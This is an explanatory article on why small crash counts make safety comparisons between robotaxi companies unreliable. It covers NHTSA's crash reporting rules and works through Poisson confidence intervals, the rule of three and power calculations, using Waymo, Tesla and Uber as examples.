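# Why small crash counts make safety comparisons between self-driving companies unreliable

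## What do the public crash records of self-driving fleets contain?

Companies that run self-driving taxis in several American cities must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for road safety. NHTSA publishes the reports and updates them monthly. Each report includes the company's name, so people often use the files to compare companies' safety. But NHTSA set up the reporting to find defects in vehicles and software, and the files lack some of the data a comparison needs, above all the distance each fleet has driven.

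### Automation levels and driverless operation

Driving automation is usually rated on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body, that runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5. A Level 2 system, which millions of privately owned cars have, steers and controls speed at the same time, but a human driver must constantly supervise it. A Level 3 system does all the driving in some circumstances, but the human must be ready to take over on request. Robotaxis use Level 4 systems, which need no human standing by as long as they stay within their operational design domain, meaning the places, roads and conditions they are designed for. Level 5 would have no such limits. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version of the reporting rules, groups Levels 3 to 5 together as automated driving systems (ADS).

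The level describes what a system can do, or what its makers intend it to do, regardless of who is in the car. Companies often run Level 4 cars with an employee on board to watch the road and intervene if needed. NHTSA counts these cars, including prototypes, as ADS vehicles too. Driverless operation means that no human driver or safety monitor is in the vehicle. Waymo calls this "rider-only" driving. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), uses "driverless operation" instead because many of these cars travel with nobody in them. A monitor can prevent a crash that the software would have had, so a supervised fleet's crash record reflects the monitors' skill as well as the system's performance.

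Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, is by far the largest operator. Waymo gives its total as 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026, most of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Tesla, the electric car maker, has a much smaller driverless record. It put its unsupervised robotaxi miles at 380,000 in July 2026, according to Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, and at 1 million six weeks later, according to Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. In December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that total includes supervised driving. (Tesla also sells cars with Level 2 driver assistance. Those cars are not part of its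 robotaxi fleet.)

Zoox, owned by Amazon, runs purpose-built robotaxis and has launched a service in Las Vegas. Cruise, owned by General Motors, stopped operating after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Neither company has an available driverless total comparable to Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues found that operators other than Waymo release very limited mileage figures or none. The known driverless distances therefore range from about a million miles, or perhaps several million, for Tesla to hundreds of millions for Waymo.

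### What companies must report

NHTSA issued the Standing General Order in June 2021 and has amended it three times. The current version took effect on June 16, 2025. It applies only to the companies it names, which are vehicle makers, makers of automation equipment and operators of ADS vehicles. There were 106 of them in May 2026, according to NHTSA's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). In that notice, NHTSA kept the order unchanged and mentioned plans to make it a permanent regulation. Private owners and independent dealers do not have to report. A named company that fails to report can face civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

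To be reportable, an incident must have happened on a publicly accessible road in the United States and must meet the order's definition of a crash. The order defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, any property damage, injury or death. The company's own vehicle can be "involved" without touching anything. For example, if a robotaxi brakes sharply and the car behind swerves into a third vehicle, the robotaxi is involved if its braking contributed to the impact or someone alleges that it did.

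The next condition is that the ADS or Level 2 system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash. An unsuccessful attempt to engage it in that period also counts. If a safety monitor takes the wheel and hits a parked car 20 seconds later, the company still has to report the crash as one with the automation engaged, even though a person was driving. NHTSA says the 30 seconds allow for the handoff between system and human, and for confusion about which of them is in control.

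The deadline then depends on how severe the crash was. The table lists the rules in force since June 2025. A "vulnerable road user" is, roughly, anyone outside a car or truck, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

| What happened in the crash | ADS engaged | Level 2 engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to a hospital for treatment, airbag deployment, or impact with a vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
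| Tow-away of any vehicle, with none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
| Only less serious consequences, with property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only less serious consequences, with damage of $1,000 or less, where the ADS vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
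| Only less serious consequences, with damage of $1,000 or less, where another vehicle struck the ADS vehicle | No report | No report |

The five-day criteria apply to everyone in the crash, so an airbag opening in the other car or a hospital trip by the other driver is enough to meet them. A minor injury without a hospital trip is not on the five-day list, and the crash is then reportable only if it also meets one of the property damage conditions.

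Both deadlines run from the day the company receives notice of the crash, which may be later than the crash. Notice can come from the vehicle's data, a customer, a news story or a lawsuit, and the company must then report the crash whether or not it has verified the facts. First reports can therefore be incomplete or wrong. If the company receives materially new information about a crash with a five-day deadline, it must file an update, but it doesn't have to look for such information.

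Of the changes in the 2025 amendment, the $1,000 threshold matters most for crash counts. Before the amendment, according to Teoh and colleagues, ADS companies had to report impacts with any damage, even if it was minor or only alleged. Now, if a driver taps the rear bumper of a robotaxi waiting at a red light and does $600 of damage, the company need not report it. The company must report the same amount of damage if the robotaxi taps the car ahead, or scrapes a pole with no other vehicle around. NHTSA says it wanted to filter out many of the cases in which another vehicle hits a stationary ADS car, because its reviewers had found minor fender-benders less useful for deciding what to investigate.

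The other changes in the 2025 amendment mostly affect paperwork. NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline that had applied to some crashes, ended monthly reports from companies with nothing to report, and stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they have different information. The older files still contain many of these duplicate reports and many trivial incidents.

### What the files show, and what they omit

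Each published entry gives the reporting company, the vehicle's make and model, and the month and year of the crash. It also lists the road surface, what the vehicle hit, its movement before the crash, the most serious alleged injury and whether airbags opened. Most entries include a short narrative. A company may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative. Without the narrative, outsiders have little information for judging how serious a crash was or how it happened.

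The files contain no mileage. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that accompanies the data, states that companies do not have to submit how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. In 2026 the agency declined to add mileage to the order. The page also warns that one company may report more crashes than another simply because it runs more vehicles for many more miles.

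That warning turns on the difference between a count and a rate. A crash count is just the number of crashes of some stated kind. Exposure is the amount of driving in which those crashes could have happened, which analysts usually measure in vehicle miles traveled. The crash rate is the count divided by the exposure, given here per million miles. Waymo's published figures allow a simple example. Through June 2026 its rider-only cars had been in 79 crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle, over 271.3 million miles:

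79 crashes ÷ 271.3 million miles = 0.29 crashes per million miles

Most of the difficulty in calculating a crash rate lies in deciding which crashes and miles to count. Waymo gives a rate of 0.67 per million miles for crashes with any reported injury, and 0.01 for crashes with a serious injury or worse. Teoh and colleagues counted police-reportable crashes, those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Their rate for Waymo's driverless cars up to the end of 2024 was 1.28 per million miles, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). All three rates describe Waymo, yet the highest is more than a hundred times the lowest. Comparing one company's airbag crashes with another's police-reportable crashes would therefore be meaningless, however many miles each had driven.

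The mileage must also cover the same driving as the crash count. Waymo publishes only its rider-only miles, but the NHTSA files also include crashes of Waymo cars that had a safety monitor on board, so an analyst must remove those crashes before calculating a rate. Tesla's driverless mileage is uncertain. Its two latest public totals, three months apart, differ by a factor of ten, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gap is growth and how much is supervised driving. A tenfold difference in mileage changes the rate just as much. Five driverless crashes would be 5 per million miles over 1 million miles, but 0.5 per million over 10 million.

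### Random error and systematic error

A fleet's true crash rate is the rate it would have over a very long stretch of the same driving. Even with a well-defined count and the right mileage, the measured rate can differ from this true rate in two ways.

Random error comes from luck in when crashes happen. If many fleets all drove exactly as safely as Waymo's, with a true rate of 0.29 airbag crashes per million miles, and each drove 1 million miles, most would record no airbag crash and have a measured rate of zero. Most of the others would record one and have a measured rate of 1.0, more than three times the true figure. None could measure exactly 0.29, because crashes are counted in whole numbers. At Waymo's mileage, one more airbag crash would raise the rate only from 0.291 to 0.295. Random error shrinks as miles and crashes accumulate, and it is large for most fleets because most have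 had few crashes, especially serious ones. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) found one crash with serious injuries among the 130 ADS crashes that 25 companies reported in the first ten months of the order.

Systematic error comes from how crashes are counted, and it biases the result in the same direction no matter how much the cars drive. For example, NHTSA notes that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data will learn of more crashes, and so report more, than one that waits for customers to complain. The problem is worst for Level 2 systems in privately owned cars. ADS vehicles generally record far more data, although NHTSA warns that their recording and transmission also vary between companies.

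Suppose two fleets both have a true rate of 2 reportable crashes per million miles, but one company learns of all its crashes and the other learns of only half. After 1 million miles each, the first might report two crashes and the second one, or the reverse, and a careful reader would draw no conclusion. After 500 million miles each, they would report about 1,000 and about 500. The second fleet would then look convincingly twice as safe, even though the difference came entirely from reporting.

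The 2025 amendment can have a similar effect. Cruise did all its driving while companies had to report every minor bump, but a fleet that started after June 2025 may leave many of those bumps out of its reports. Differences in where fleets drive, or in whether a monitor is on board, can also distort a comparison. The only remedy is to correct for the mismatch or to compare only crashes and driving that match. The margins of error usually given with a crash rate don't account for these mismatches, because they measure only random error.

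## How uncertain is a crash rate based on a few crashes?

More miles reduce the random error in a crash rate only because more crashes occur. A rate based on two crashes has the same uncertainty, as a percentage of the rate, whether the fleet drove 500,000 miles or 500 million. Quantifying this uncertainty requires a model of how crash counts vary by chance, usually the Poisson model.

### The Poisson model

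If a fleet's true crash rate is λ crashes per million miles and it drives m million miles, its expected number of crashes is μ = λ × m. This is the average number it would have if it repeated the same driving many times. To find the probability of no crashes, we can divide the driving into a very large number n of stretches, each too short to contain two crashes. If every stretch has the same small probability of a crash, μ/n, and a crash on one stretch does not change the probability of a crash on any other, then the probability of no crashes is (1 − μ/n)^n. As the stretches get shorter and n grows, this approaches e^(−μ), where e is about 2.718.

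Other counts take one more step. There are about n^k/k! ways to choose which k stretches have a crash (k! is 1 × 2 × ... × k, and 0! is 1), and each choice has a probability of about (μ/n)^k × e^(−μ). Multiplying the two cancels the n and leaves the probability of exactly k crashes:

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

Under a Poisson model, a fleet with an expected count of 2 crashes has a 14% chance of no crash, 27% of one, 27% of two, 18% of three and 14% of four or more. Waymo's statisticians use the same model to evaluate new software. Their paper *Behavioral Event Detection and Rate Estimation for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (2023) treats the expected number of undesirable driving events as proportional to the miles driven, and reports that the kinds of event that matter most in practice are very sparse, with fewer than five to ten cases.

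In the Poisson model, the variance equals the expected count μ, so the standard deviation, the typical distance between a count and its expected value, is √μ. The standard deviation is 10% of the expected count when 100 crashes are expected (10 crashes) and 50% when 4 are expected (2 crashes). This relative error is √μ/μ = 1/√μ, so halving it requires four times as many crashes.

Public health statisticians face the same problem with rare causes of death. For data up to 2022, the US National Center for Health Statistics printed an asterisk in place of any death rate based on fewer than 20 deaths, which corresponds to a relative error of about 23% or more. In *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*, Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues call that limit convenient but "somewhat arbitrary". Most self-driving fleets have had fewer than 20 serious crashes,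 so the same rule would exclude their serious-crash rates.

### The exact 95% interval

An analyst has to estimate the expected number of crashes from the number observed. Taking the observed count plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations works well for large counts but can give impossible values for small ones. For two crashes, it gives 2 ± 2.8, a range that includes negative numbers of crashes.

Porter (2025), in *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution*, compares a range of better methods and recommends the classic one, the Garwood interval. Its lower limit is the expected count at which the observed number of crashes *or more* would occur only 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit is the expected count at which the observed number *or fewer* would occur only 2.5% of the time. For two crashes the limits solve these equations:

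Lower limit: 1 − e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.025, so μ = 0.24

Upper limit: e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2) = 0.025, so μ = 7.22

For a crash count of n above zero, the Excel formulas GAMMAINV(0.025, n, 1) and GAMMAINV(0.975, n + 1, 1) give the lower and upper limits for the count. With no crashes, the lower limit is zero. Dividing both limits by the miles driven gives the limits for the crash rate.

The table gives the interval for several crash counts. The limits for counts up to 20 are from McGill University's *Confidence limits for the expectation*, those for 50 are calculated from CDC's *Lower and upper 95 percent confidence limit factors*, and those for 100 are calculated with the formula.

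| Crashes counted | 95% interval for the expected count | Upper limit ÷ lower limit | Relative error (1/√count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.69 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.57 | 220 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.22 | 30 | 71% |
| 5 | 1.62 to 11.7 | 7.2 | 45% |
| 10 | 4.80 to 18.4 | 3.8 | 32% |
| 20 | 12.2 to 30.9 | 2.5 | 22% |
| 50 | 37.1 to 65.9 | 1.8 | 14% |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 | 1.5 | 10% |

If a company has had two crashes, its highest plausible crash rate is 30 times the lowest. With ten crashes, it is still almost four times the lowest. Waymo had 79 airbag crashes in 271.3 million miles, so its true rate is plausibly between 0.23 and 0.36 per million miles, a range narrow enough for many purposes.

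"95%" describes the method. If the Poisson model holds and many analysts calculate such intervals from many fleets' records, at least 95% of the intervals will contain the true value. The real share is somewhat higher because crashes come in whole numbers. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* shows that the chance of missing on either side is always below 2.5%. The exact interval is therefore a little wider than necessary, and statisticians have devised narrower ones. Porter still prefers Garwood's exact interval, partly because it behaves sensibly as the count or the confidence level changes.

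### Two crashes in Austin

The July 2026 IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues counted only two police-reportable crashes of driverless Waymo cars in Austin in 2024, over 0.555 million miles. That is 3.60 crashes per million miles, against 3.48 for human drivers in the same area. The study describes Waymo's rate as 3% higher, which matches the rounded rates, and IIHS's news release, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), describes it as 4% higher, which matches the unrounded ones. Waymo's rate was well below the human rate in all the other cities, so these two crashes were enough for Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* to call Austin "the exception". IIHS and Axios both mentioned the small sample, but neither gave an interval for Austin's rate.

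The exact interval for two crashes runs from 0.24 to 7.22. Dividing by 0.555 million miles gives 0.44 to 13.0 crashes per million miles. Waymo's true rate in Austin could therefore have been anywhere from 87% lower than the human rate to 3.7 times as high. The human rate adds almost no uncertainty because it is based on 32,843 crashes.

Waymo's Austin rate was based on two crashes. With one crash, the rate would have been 1.80 per million, and the release would have reported it as 48% lower than the human rate. With three, it would have been 5.41 per million, or 55% higher. A different judgment about one borderline crash report would also have changed the count by one.

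At the human rate, Waymo's 0.555 million miles in Austin would produce 1.93 crashes on average. Waymo had two, the nearest whole number. But at Waymo's rate for the four cities together, 1.28 per million miles, the expected count in Austin would be 0.71, and the chance of two or more crashes would still be about 16%. The Austin count is therefore too small to distinguish a fleet that crashes as often as local human drivers from one that crashes about a third as often.

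### No crashes at all

A count of zero gives a measured rate of zero, which is certainly too low for any real fleet. An upper limit is still possible. The Poisson probability of no crashes is e^(−μ), and this falls to 5% when μ is 3.00. If the expected count had been above 3, a clean record would have been a piece of luck with less than a 5% chance. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after m million miles with no crash, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/m per million miles. (The table has 3.69 for a count of zero because the two-sided interval reserves only 2.5% for each side.)

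Waymo's two Austin crashes caused no injuries, so its measured injury crash rate over 0.555 million miles there was zero, against 1.42 per million miles for human drivers. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate is 3/0.555, or 5.4 per million miles, nearly four times the human rate. A fleet with the same injury crash rate as human drivers would have no injury crashes over that distance 45% of the time.

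Estimating the rate of fatal crashes takes far more driving than estimating the rate of less severe ones. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles through 2024, and their table lists the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate as 0.00, without a confidence interval. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate could have been as high as 0.06 per million miles, or 2.7 times the human rate of 0.022, although other evidence, such as the low injury rate, makes that unlikely.

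The rule can also be used in reverse, to find how many miles a fleet needs to demonstrate a given rate. *How Safe Is Tesla Autopilot* (2016) did this after the first death involving Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, at about 130 million miles. That was more than the 94 million miles human drivers then averaged per death, but too few to show that Autopilot was at least as good as a human driver. For 95% confidence, Tesla would have needed 282 million miles (3 × 94 million) with no deaths. With one death, it needed 446 million, and a second would raise that to about 592 million.

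### Small counts inside a large fleet

Waymo's cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in 50 million miles, enough for a fairly narrow interval. But Teoh and colleagues also divided those crashes by type, and most types had only a handful. Only one type, side-on and angled collisions, with 23 crashes, would have met the health statisticians' old rule for publishing a rate.

The next table shows some of these results. The expected count is the number of crashes human drivers would have had over Waymo's mileage at the study's human crash rates. The rate ratio is Waymo's crash rate divided by the human rate.

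| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Rate ratio | Published 95% interval | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 64 | 203 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.40 |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 | 0.01 to 1.32 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 | 0.25 to 3.48 |
| With a fixed object | 1 | 6.5 | 0.15 | 0.02 to 1.09 | under 0.01 to 0.86 |
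| Rear-ending another vehicle | 2 | 21.7 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 | 0.01 to 0.33 |

The intervals for pedestrian and cyclist crashes both include a ratio of 1, which would mean no difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers. The data therefore don't establish that Waymo's cars are better than humans at avoiding pedestrians, though their crash rate was 76% lower, or worse around cyclists, where their rate was 19% higher. With one fewer cyclist crash, that rate would have been 21% lower than the human rate.

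The published intervals match a common approximation that multiplies and divides the estimate by e^(1.96/√count). *Applying the compound Poisson process model* (Kegler, 2007) describes this method, which treats the logarithm of the rate as following a symmetrical bell curve. That is reasonable for the 64 crashes of all types together, where the approximate and exact intervals nearly agree. For a single crash, the approximation puts both limits a factor of 7.1 from the estimate, but the exact lower limit is proportionally much further from the estimate than the exact upper limit. In the pedestrian row, the exact method lowers the upper limit from 1.69 to 1.32 without changing the conclusion. In the fixed-object row, the approximate interval includes 1 and the exact one does not, so whether this evidence shows that Waymo hits fewer fixed objects than human drivers depends on the formula used.

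A small crash count can still be informative when the rate it is compared with is known almost exactly and predicts many crashes. Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle twice, while human drivers would have done so about 22 times over the same distance. Luck can't plausibly explain a gap that wide, although the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate could be as low as 0.01 or as high as 0.33. When two small fleets are compared, both counts are uncertain, and there may be no well-measured rate to compare them with.

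### Uber's single death

The extreme case is a rate calculated from one crash. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode, with a backup driver on board, struck and killed pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Streetsblog USA's *Car Companies Failed at Regulating Themselves* (2018) reported that Uber's cars had logged about 3 million miles, while human drivers in the United States had one death for every 86 million miles. Taken at face value, those figures imply that Uber's cars were about 29 times as deadly per mile as human drivers.

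The program's mileage is only roughly known. Streetsblog California's *If Self-Driving Cars Aren't Safer Than Human Drivers* (2018), citing Forbes, reported that the program had passed 2 million miles the previous September and was adding a million every 100 days. At that pace, it would have reached 3.7 to 4.0 million by the day of the crash. *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018), a mailing-list post by a NASA engineer, gave a pace of only about 20,000 miles a week, which would put the total nearer 2.5 million. Depending on which total is used, the program's fatality rate per mile would be 22 to 34 times that of human drivers.

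The single death is a far larger source of error. With 3 million miles, the exact interval for the ratio runs from 0.7 to 160. This includes 1, so the data don't formally rule out a fleet as safe as human drivers, though such a fleet would have had only a 3.4% chance of a death in so few miles. Smith also calculated the rate as if the death had happened in California, where driverless cars tested for roughly 485,000 miles in 2017, and got about 200 times the human rate. He rightly suspected that the numerator, one death, was "too small to be statistically reliable".

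The 3.4% is weaker evidence against Uber than it looks, because people did the calculation in response to a death. It would be fairly strong evidence if someone had chosen Uber's fleet and those 3 million miles in advance, then waited to see what happened. The day before the crash, dividing deaths by miles would have given a rate of zero, and hardly anyone would have published it. Any fleet that has its first death before reaching 86 million miles will appear to have a higher death rate than human drivers that day, whatever its true rate.

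The choice of fleet causes a similar problem. If 20 companies each tested cars for 3 million miles, and all the cars were exactly as safe as human drivers, who average one death per 86 million miles, the chance of at least one death in the combined 60 million miles would be 1 − e^(−60/86), or about 50%. If one company had a single death, dividing it by that company's 3 million miles would make its cars look 29 times as deadly as human drivers, while the other 19 companies would have a measured death rate of zero.

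An analyst can avoid both problems by fixing the fleets and the mileage in advance, or by starting a new count after the crash that raised the question. Neither method helps much when the fleet stops driving, as Uber's did. In that case, how the crash happened was better evidence than the crash rate. According to Streetsblog California, police said that neither the car nor the backup driver had braked significantly before the impact, which is concerning however many miles the fleet had driven.

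### Why the true uncertainty is larger

The Poisson model assumes that crashes are independent and that the underlying rate stays the same. Real crashes often break both assumptions, and their counts then vary more than the model allows. Statisticians call this overdispersion, and it is normal in road safety data. The Poisson model requires the variance to equal the mean, which *Crash Frequency Models Part 1* (2021), a set of lecture slides from Texas A&M University, describes as "extremely rare". The slides explain that the probability of a crash differs from case to case and that some risk factors are missing from the data.

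Crashes can occur in clusters, which breaks the assumption that they are independent. Every car in a robotaxi fleet may run the same software, so a single fault can cause several crashes before the company fixes it. One crash can also involve two of the fleet's own cars. Teoh and colleagues mention two minor sideswipes between Cruise cars in 2023. An analyst who counts vehicles instead of crashes would count four from those two events.

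Kegler measured the effect of ignoring clusters, using violent deaths instead of crashes. In one data set, 31 young people had died in 25 incidents, six of which had two victims each. Allowing for the pairs made the 95% interval for the death rate 19% wider. Kegler then simulated 100,000 data sets for each of several patterns of clustering. When one incident in 20 had two victims, the ordinary 95% interval, which ignores clustering, contained the true rate about 94% of the time. When three in ten had several victims, it contained the true rate only about 86% of the time, so it missed nearly three times as often as it should.

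A changing crash rate has a different effect, which grows with the count. A common model for crash data, given in lecture notes from Purdue University, adds a second term to the variance:

Variance = μ + α × μ²

Here α measures how much the underlying rate varies, and setting it to zero gives the Poisson model. Suppose a fleet's true rate typically differs by 30% from one software release to the next, which makes α 0.3², or 0.09. For a release with an expected count of 2, the standard deviation rises only from 1.41 to 1.54, because chance already accounts for most of the variation. With an expected count of 100, it rises from 10 to 32. Overdispersion therefore matters most for the intervals that look most precise, in the last rows of the first table.

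If a fleet's crash rate changes over the years but its crashes are otherwise independent, the total count still follows the Poisson model, and the interval is correct for the average of all the miles driven. But it is too narrow for the latest software release, which may be better or worse than that average. Waymo's rates in the IIHS study were 3.05 police-reportable crashes per million miles in 2021 (one crash), zero in 2022, 1.75 in 2023 (16 crashes, with an exact interval of 1.0 to 2.8) and 1.18 in 2024 (47 crashes, with an exact interval of 0.9 to 1.6). Waymo's driving may have improved between 2023 and 2024, or the difference may be due to luck or a shift in where the cars drove.

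An analyst also can't determine how much overdispersion there is from so few crashes. Kegler notes that incidents with several victims are obvious in the records, while other extra variation in the number of incidents is harder to detect. An analyst with five crashes has to assume a value for α or take one from other data. Waiting for more crashes helps only partly, because by the time a fleet has had enough, much of its record may come from software it no longer uses.

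## How many crashes does it take to tell two fleets apart?

When two companies' fleets are compared, both crash counts are uncertain. If the fleets have driven the same distance, it takes about 75 crashes combined to reliably detect a twofold difference in their crash rates, and about 950 to detect a 20% difference. About a dozen can be enough to detect a tenfold difference.

### The rate ratio and the exact test

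Suppose Fleet A has had 10 crashes in 5 million miles and Fleet B has had 4 in 1 million. Fleet A's measured rate is 2 crashes per million miles and Fleet B's is 4, so the rate ratio (Fleet B's rate divided by Fleet A's) is 2. Luck could produce that ratio even if both fleets had the same true rate. But calculating how often that would happen seems to require knowing the shared rate, which is unknown.

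Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004), in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*, trace the standard solution to a 1940 paper by Przyborowski and Wilenski. The analyst takes the total number of crashes, here 14, as given and looks only at their split between the fleets. If the true rates are equal, a crash is equally likely on any of the 6 million miles. Fleet B drove one-sixth of those miles, so each crash has a 1 in 6 chance of being Fleet B's. Its crash count then varies like the number of sixes in 14 rolls of a fair die.

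The same result follows from the Poisson model, as *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) proves. Let μA and μB be the two fleets' expected counts. The probability that Fleet A has a crashes and Fleet B has b, given a total of n, is the product of their two Poisson probabilities divided by the Poisson probability of n. The exponential terms cancel and leave a binomial probability:

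P(b, given n) = n! / (a! × b!) × (1 − p)^a × p^b, where p = μB / (μA + μB)

If both fleets have the same true rate λ, then p = 1λ / (5λ + 1λ) = 1/6. Because λ cancels, we can run the test without knowing it.

On average, Fleet B would have 2.3 of the 14 crashes. The chance that it would have four or more is 0.19. This is the one-sided p-value, which covers only outcomes where Fleet B looks at least this bad. Unless the analyst had a reason to suspect Fleet B in advance, they should also count outcomes where Fleet A looks equally bad. The usual two-sided p-value does this by doubling the figure, to 0.39. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05, and 0.39 is far above that.

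The same reasoning gives a confidence interval for the ratio. Fay (2022), in *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates*, starts with the exact interval for Fleet B's share of the crashes and converts each end to a rate ratio:

Rate ratio = p / (1 − p) × (Fleet A's miles / Fleet B's miles)

Fleet B had 4 of the 14 crashes, and the exact 95% interval for its share runs from 0.084 to 0.581. Its crash rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.46 to 6.9 times Fleet A's.

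This test is slightly too strict when counts are small. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson found that its false alarm rate was below the nominal 5%, so it missed some real differences. They proposed a more powerful test, whose false alarm rate exceeds the nominal rate only occasionally and by very little. In one of their examples, a buyer of clover seed finds no weed seeds in one sample and three in another of the same size. The two-sided p-value is 0.25 with the standard test and 0.088 with theirs. The choice of test matters less as counts grow.

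### Why overlapping intervals are not a test

Separate 95% intervals for two fleets, calculated as in the previous section, often overlap even when the fleets really differ, so overlap isn't enough to conclude that they don't.

Two fleets' crash rates can differ by a statistically significant amount even when their confidence intervals overlap. Suppose each fleet drives 20 million miles, and one has 30 crashes and the other 50. The exact 95% intervals for their expected counts are 20.2 to 42.8 and 37.1 to 65.9, which overlap. If the fleets had equal rates, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time, so the difference is significant at the 5% level.

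The shortcut fails because both estimates would have to be off, in opposite directions, for the true rates to meet in the overlap, and that is less likely than one estimate being off. If both measured rates have the same standard error s, the intervals separate only when the rates differ by more than 2 × 1.96 × s, or 3.92s. But the standard error of the difference is √2 × s, so a gap of 1.96 × √2 × s, or 2.77s, is already significant. Requiring separate intervals therefore means requiring a p-value below about 0.006 instead of 0.05.

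The shortcut is safer in the other direction. If two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is almost always significant.

### Crashes needed to detect a difference

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing a real difference of that size.

The required number of crashes follows from the relative error of a count, 1/√count. Taking logarithms turns the ratio of two rates into a difference and their relative errors into ordinary ones. The variances of two independent errors add, so for fleets with a and b crashes:

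Variance of ln(rate ratio) ≈ 1/a + 1/b

For 10 and 4 crashes, the variance is 0.35 and the standard error is 0.59. The approximate 95% interval is 0.63 to 6.4, somewhat narrower than the exact interval.

To be significant at the two-sided 5% level, the logarithm of the measured ratio must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The true value must lie another 0.84 standard errors out for 80% of measurements to pass that mark. The total is 2.80 standard errors. If the fleets drive equal distances and the true ratio is R, the riskier fleet has R times as many crashes as the safer one on average, so b = R × a. Solving for a gives the expected crashes in the safer fleet:

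a = 2.80² × (1 + 1/R) / (ln R)²

For a twofold difference, this is 7.85 × 1.5 / 0.480, or about 24.5 crashes in the safer fleet and 49 in the other.

The next table converts the crash counts into miles. We assume that the safer fleet has the rates Teoh and colleagues found for Waymo's driverless cars through 2024, which were 1.28 police-reportable crashes and 0.28 injury crashes per million miles. Those cars had no fatal crashes, so the last column uses the human drivers' rate of 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles.

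| True rate ratio | Expected crashes in the two fleets | Miles per fleet, police-reportable crashes | Miles per fleet, injury crashes | Miles per fleet, fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 433 and 519 | 338 million | 1.5 billion | 20 billion |
| 1.5 | 80 and 119 | 62 million | 284 million | 3.6 billion |
| 2 | 25 and 49 | 19 million | 88 million | 1.1 billion |
| 5 | 3 and 16 | 2.4 million | 11 million | 140 million |
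| 10 | 1 and 11 | 0.9 million | 3.9 million | 50 million |

(The formula is unreliable for very small counts, so the last two rows come from the exact test.)

Krishnamoorthy and Thomson's exact calculations support the formula. They used a one-sided 5% test, which needs fewer events than a two-sided test. For a twofold difference at 80% power, they found that the standard test needs expected counts of about 20 and 40. The formula, adjusted for a one-sided test, gives 19 and 39.

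The driving needed to detect a difference rises steeply as the difference shrinks. Detecting a 20% difference takes almost 18 times as much driving as detecting a twofold one. Yet a 20% difference matters if the fleets are large. Over 100 million miles at the rates in the table, it would mean about 26 extra police-reportable crashes, including about 6 with injuries.

Waymo can now cover some of these distances quickly. Its total rose from more than 220 million rider-only miles through March 2026 (Waymo, 2026) to 271.3 million through June, an increase of roughly 50 million miles in one quarter. At that pace, it drives 19 million miles in about five weeks, 88 million in about five months and 1.1 billion in more than five years. A fleet that drives 1 million miles a quarter would need almost five years to reach 19 million and 22 years to reach 88 million.

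Even 1.1 billion miles is probably too few to compare deaths, because safer fleets have fewer crashes per mile. Waymo's injury crash rate was about 81% below the human rate. If a fleet's fatal crash rate were also that far below the human rate, each fleet would need to drive almost 6 billion miles to reveal a twofold difference.

All these figures assume that crash counts follow a Poisson distribution. If the variance is twice what that distribution predicts, telling two fleets apart takes twice as many crashes, and so twice as many miles.

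### The smaller fleet's count sets the limit

The two fleets in a real comparison rarely have equal mileage. If one has driven so much more that its crash count, b, is huge, the 1/b term in the variance formula is close to zero, but the 1/a term is unchanged. A fleet with four crashes contributes 0.25 to the variance however many crashes the other fleet has had.

Suppose Fleet A, from the first example, drives 500 million miles instead of 5 million and crashes at the same rate, for a total of 1,000 crashes. Fleet B still has 4 crashes in 1 million miles, so the measured ratio is still 2. The exact interval narrows only from 0.46–6.9 to 0.54–5.1, and the one-sided p-value falls from 0.19 to 0.14.

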